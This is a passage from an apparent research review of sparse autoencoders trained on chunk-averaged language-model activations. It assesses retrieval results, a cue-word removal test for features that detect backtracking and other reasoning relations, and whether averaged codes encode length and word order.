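
Among the sampled features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's were abstract, compared with 17.2% of the BatchTopK baseline's. Features for topics count as abstract, so the result doesn't show that Mean-Chunk has more features for reasoning.

Cross-Chunk did best at finding related passages. The task was to match a passage with another from the same document that shared very little of its vocabulary, out of 749 candidates of equal length. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two baselines, and 0.7% for guessing.

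For this test, Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level codes, which seems reasonable. *Latent Terms* (2026) also sums token codes to search documents, and argues that taking the maximum discards useful evidence from repeated weak activations. But it rescales the sums before ranking the documents, and a similar adjustment might have helped the token-level baselines here.

Averaging alone didn't improve every task. On average, 66.6% of a scientific paper's nearest neighbours in the code belonged to the same field with Mean-Chunk, compared with 66.7% with the BatchTopK baseline and 70.6% with Cross-Chunk. The token-level baselines did better in economics and mathematics.

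Success at finding related passages may even be a disadvantage for studying steps. The two steps of the pen solution come from the same text and are about the same pens, so a code that emphasises what they share will make them look alike. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary dense network could predict 67.7% of the variance in a passage's average from the average of its neighbour. The share could well be higher for consecutive steps of one solution.

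### Removing the cue words

The most relevant experiment tests whether features detect reasoning or the words that often accompany it. It covers five relations: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and induction from examples. It works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, writes 500 passages for each relation, of about 280 to 420 words each. The researchers set 100 of them aside for the final test.
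2. For each SAE and relation, they choose one feature from the remaining passages. It has to be active on many passages with that relation and on few passages with other relations or from the Pile.
3. They set a cut-off for each feature so that it wrongly detects the relation in at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents.
4. DeepSeek V4 Pro writes two new versions of every test passage. The cue-free version keeps the relation but removes the usual words for it. The cue-only version keeps such words, along with the topic and setting, but removes the relation.
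5. The researchers apply the same features and cut-offs to all three versions.

For backtracking, a cue-free text might say that Ana set out by bus, found the road flooded and took the train instead. A cue-only text might say that she had to wait for the bus, which then took her to the shop as planned.

Mean-Chunk's feature detected backtracking in 66% of the cue-free passages, while the features of both token-level baselines detected it in under 5%. With 100 passages, the uncertainty around 66% is roughly 9 points either way, much smaller than the gap of more than 60 points.

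Wang and colleagues report that Mean-Chunk also rejected the cue-only passages. This control matters because a feature active on any travel story would pass the cue-free test. The cue-only passages have the same topics and author as the others, so neither subject matter nor DeepSeek's style can easily explain Mean-Chunk's success.

The combined score for all five relations averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. A feature that never activated would score 50%. The BatchTopK baseline scored 46.6%. The Temporal SAE scored 25.9%, so its features must have wrongly detected a relation in at least 48% of the cue-only passages.

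But on the original passages, the Temporal SAE detected more of the reasoning than any other method. Many of those passages contain cue words, so a strong response to these words would explain both results. A feature that responds to cue words may be the better detector if a researcher only wants to find ordinary examples of backtracking.

### How far the cue test can be trusted

The test is harder for the token-level baselines than for the chunk-level SAEs. Wang and colleagues looked up the words that activated the baselines' chosen features, removed those words from the cue-free versions and put them into the cue-only versions. They did nothing comparable for Mean-Chunk. They justify this by correctly noting that a useful detector should work without such words, but Mean-Chunk's feature may have other weaknesses that the passages don't expose. Ma and colleagues' search for counterexamples,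 which every token-level feature they examined failed, would be a good test of that feature.

The passages also suit averaging because DeepSeek V4 Pro was instructed to spread each relation over at least two stretches of 128 tokens. But in a chain of thought, a model may abandon a plan in one short sentence, and averaging over 128 tokens would dilute the evidence.

Another limitation is that each method had only one feature per relation. Several BatchTopK features together might represent backtracking even though a single one failed, so the token-level code may still contain the information. A probe trained on the full codes of the original passages and tested on those of the cue-free ones would check this.

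The results also depend on how the researchers pooled the codes. Pooling within 128-token stretches made the BatchTopK feature better at rejecting decoys but worse at detecting the original passages. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that training on averages can produce a single feature for backtracking that doesn't rely on the words that usually signal it.

Wang and colleagues also tested how 1,000 features per method affect the model's writing by adding their directions as it wrote. A language model judged whether the text moved towards each feature's description, and Mean-Chunk had the highest average score. But they tried at least five strengths for each feature and kept only the best score, so luck raises the average. Scoring random directions the same way would show by how much. Most of the descriptions were also of properties of a passage, such as its topic or style, so the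 test isn't evidence that the features can correct a reasoning step.

### From passages to steps

Most reasoning steps are shorter than the texts in these experiments. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Wang and colleagues' shortest passages have 32 tokens, and the average passage has about 198, or nearly seven such sentences. Their passages begin and end at fixed token counts, so they can start in the middle of one step and end in the middle of another.

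Neither Der and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues test whether their features predict the length or first token of a text. Der and colleagues come closest, with a comparison of concise and thorough answers taken from another study. Turn-averaged features for terse statements and "ultra-brief" definitions were more active in the concise answers, but so was a token-level feature for compressed summaries. These features describe a terse style, and answers in that style can still differ in token count.

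Averages might contain more information about length than one would expect. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged word vectors over Wikipedia sentences and trained a classifier to predict from each average which of eight length ranges the sentence fell in. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the size of the vectors, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range.

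Unrelated vectors partly cancel when averaged, so an average over more tokens tends to be shorter. If the token vectors were independent and centred on zero, the average for step 1 of the pen problem would be about 14% longer than the average for step 2. But activations in a language model also have a large part in common, which doesn't cancel. If this shared part had the same squared length as the part that varies between tokens, the difference would shrink to about 1%.

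A Mean-Chunk feature could also distinguish short passages from long ones through a position signal. Wang and colleagues restart the position count for every passage, so the average position is about 16 in a passage of 32 tokens and 256 in one of 512. In a complete solution, the count continues from one step to the next, so the average would mainly show where the step is in the solution.

Word order can also be partly inferred from an average, even though averaging ignores order. Adi and colleagues' classifier identified which of two words came first 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some words usually come before others, so knowing which words are present is often enough. In a subtraction, a probe might predict that "60" comes before "18" because the larger number usually comes first. It would then be wrong when the smaller number comes first, which is when order matters most.

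In the same study, autoencoders that had to reproduce the sentence word by word did much better. With enough dimensions, their codes gave the right length range 82% to 87% of the time, and the largest codes gave the right word order 91% of the time. SSAE's success with length fits this older pattern, in which a code keeps the surface details that its decoder needs.

A direct test for reasoning would apply Wang and colleagues' design to individual steps. Researchers could train a token-level SAE, a Mean-Chunk SAE on step averages and an SAE that predicts the next step's average, all on the same solutions. Probes for length would need the norm of the average as a baseline. Probes for correctness would need pairs of steps that differ only in the result, such as "60 − 18 = 42" and "60 − 18 = 32".
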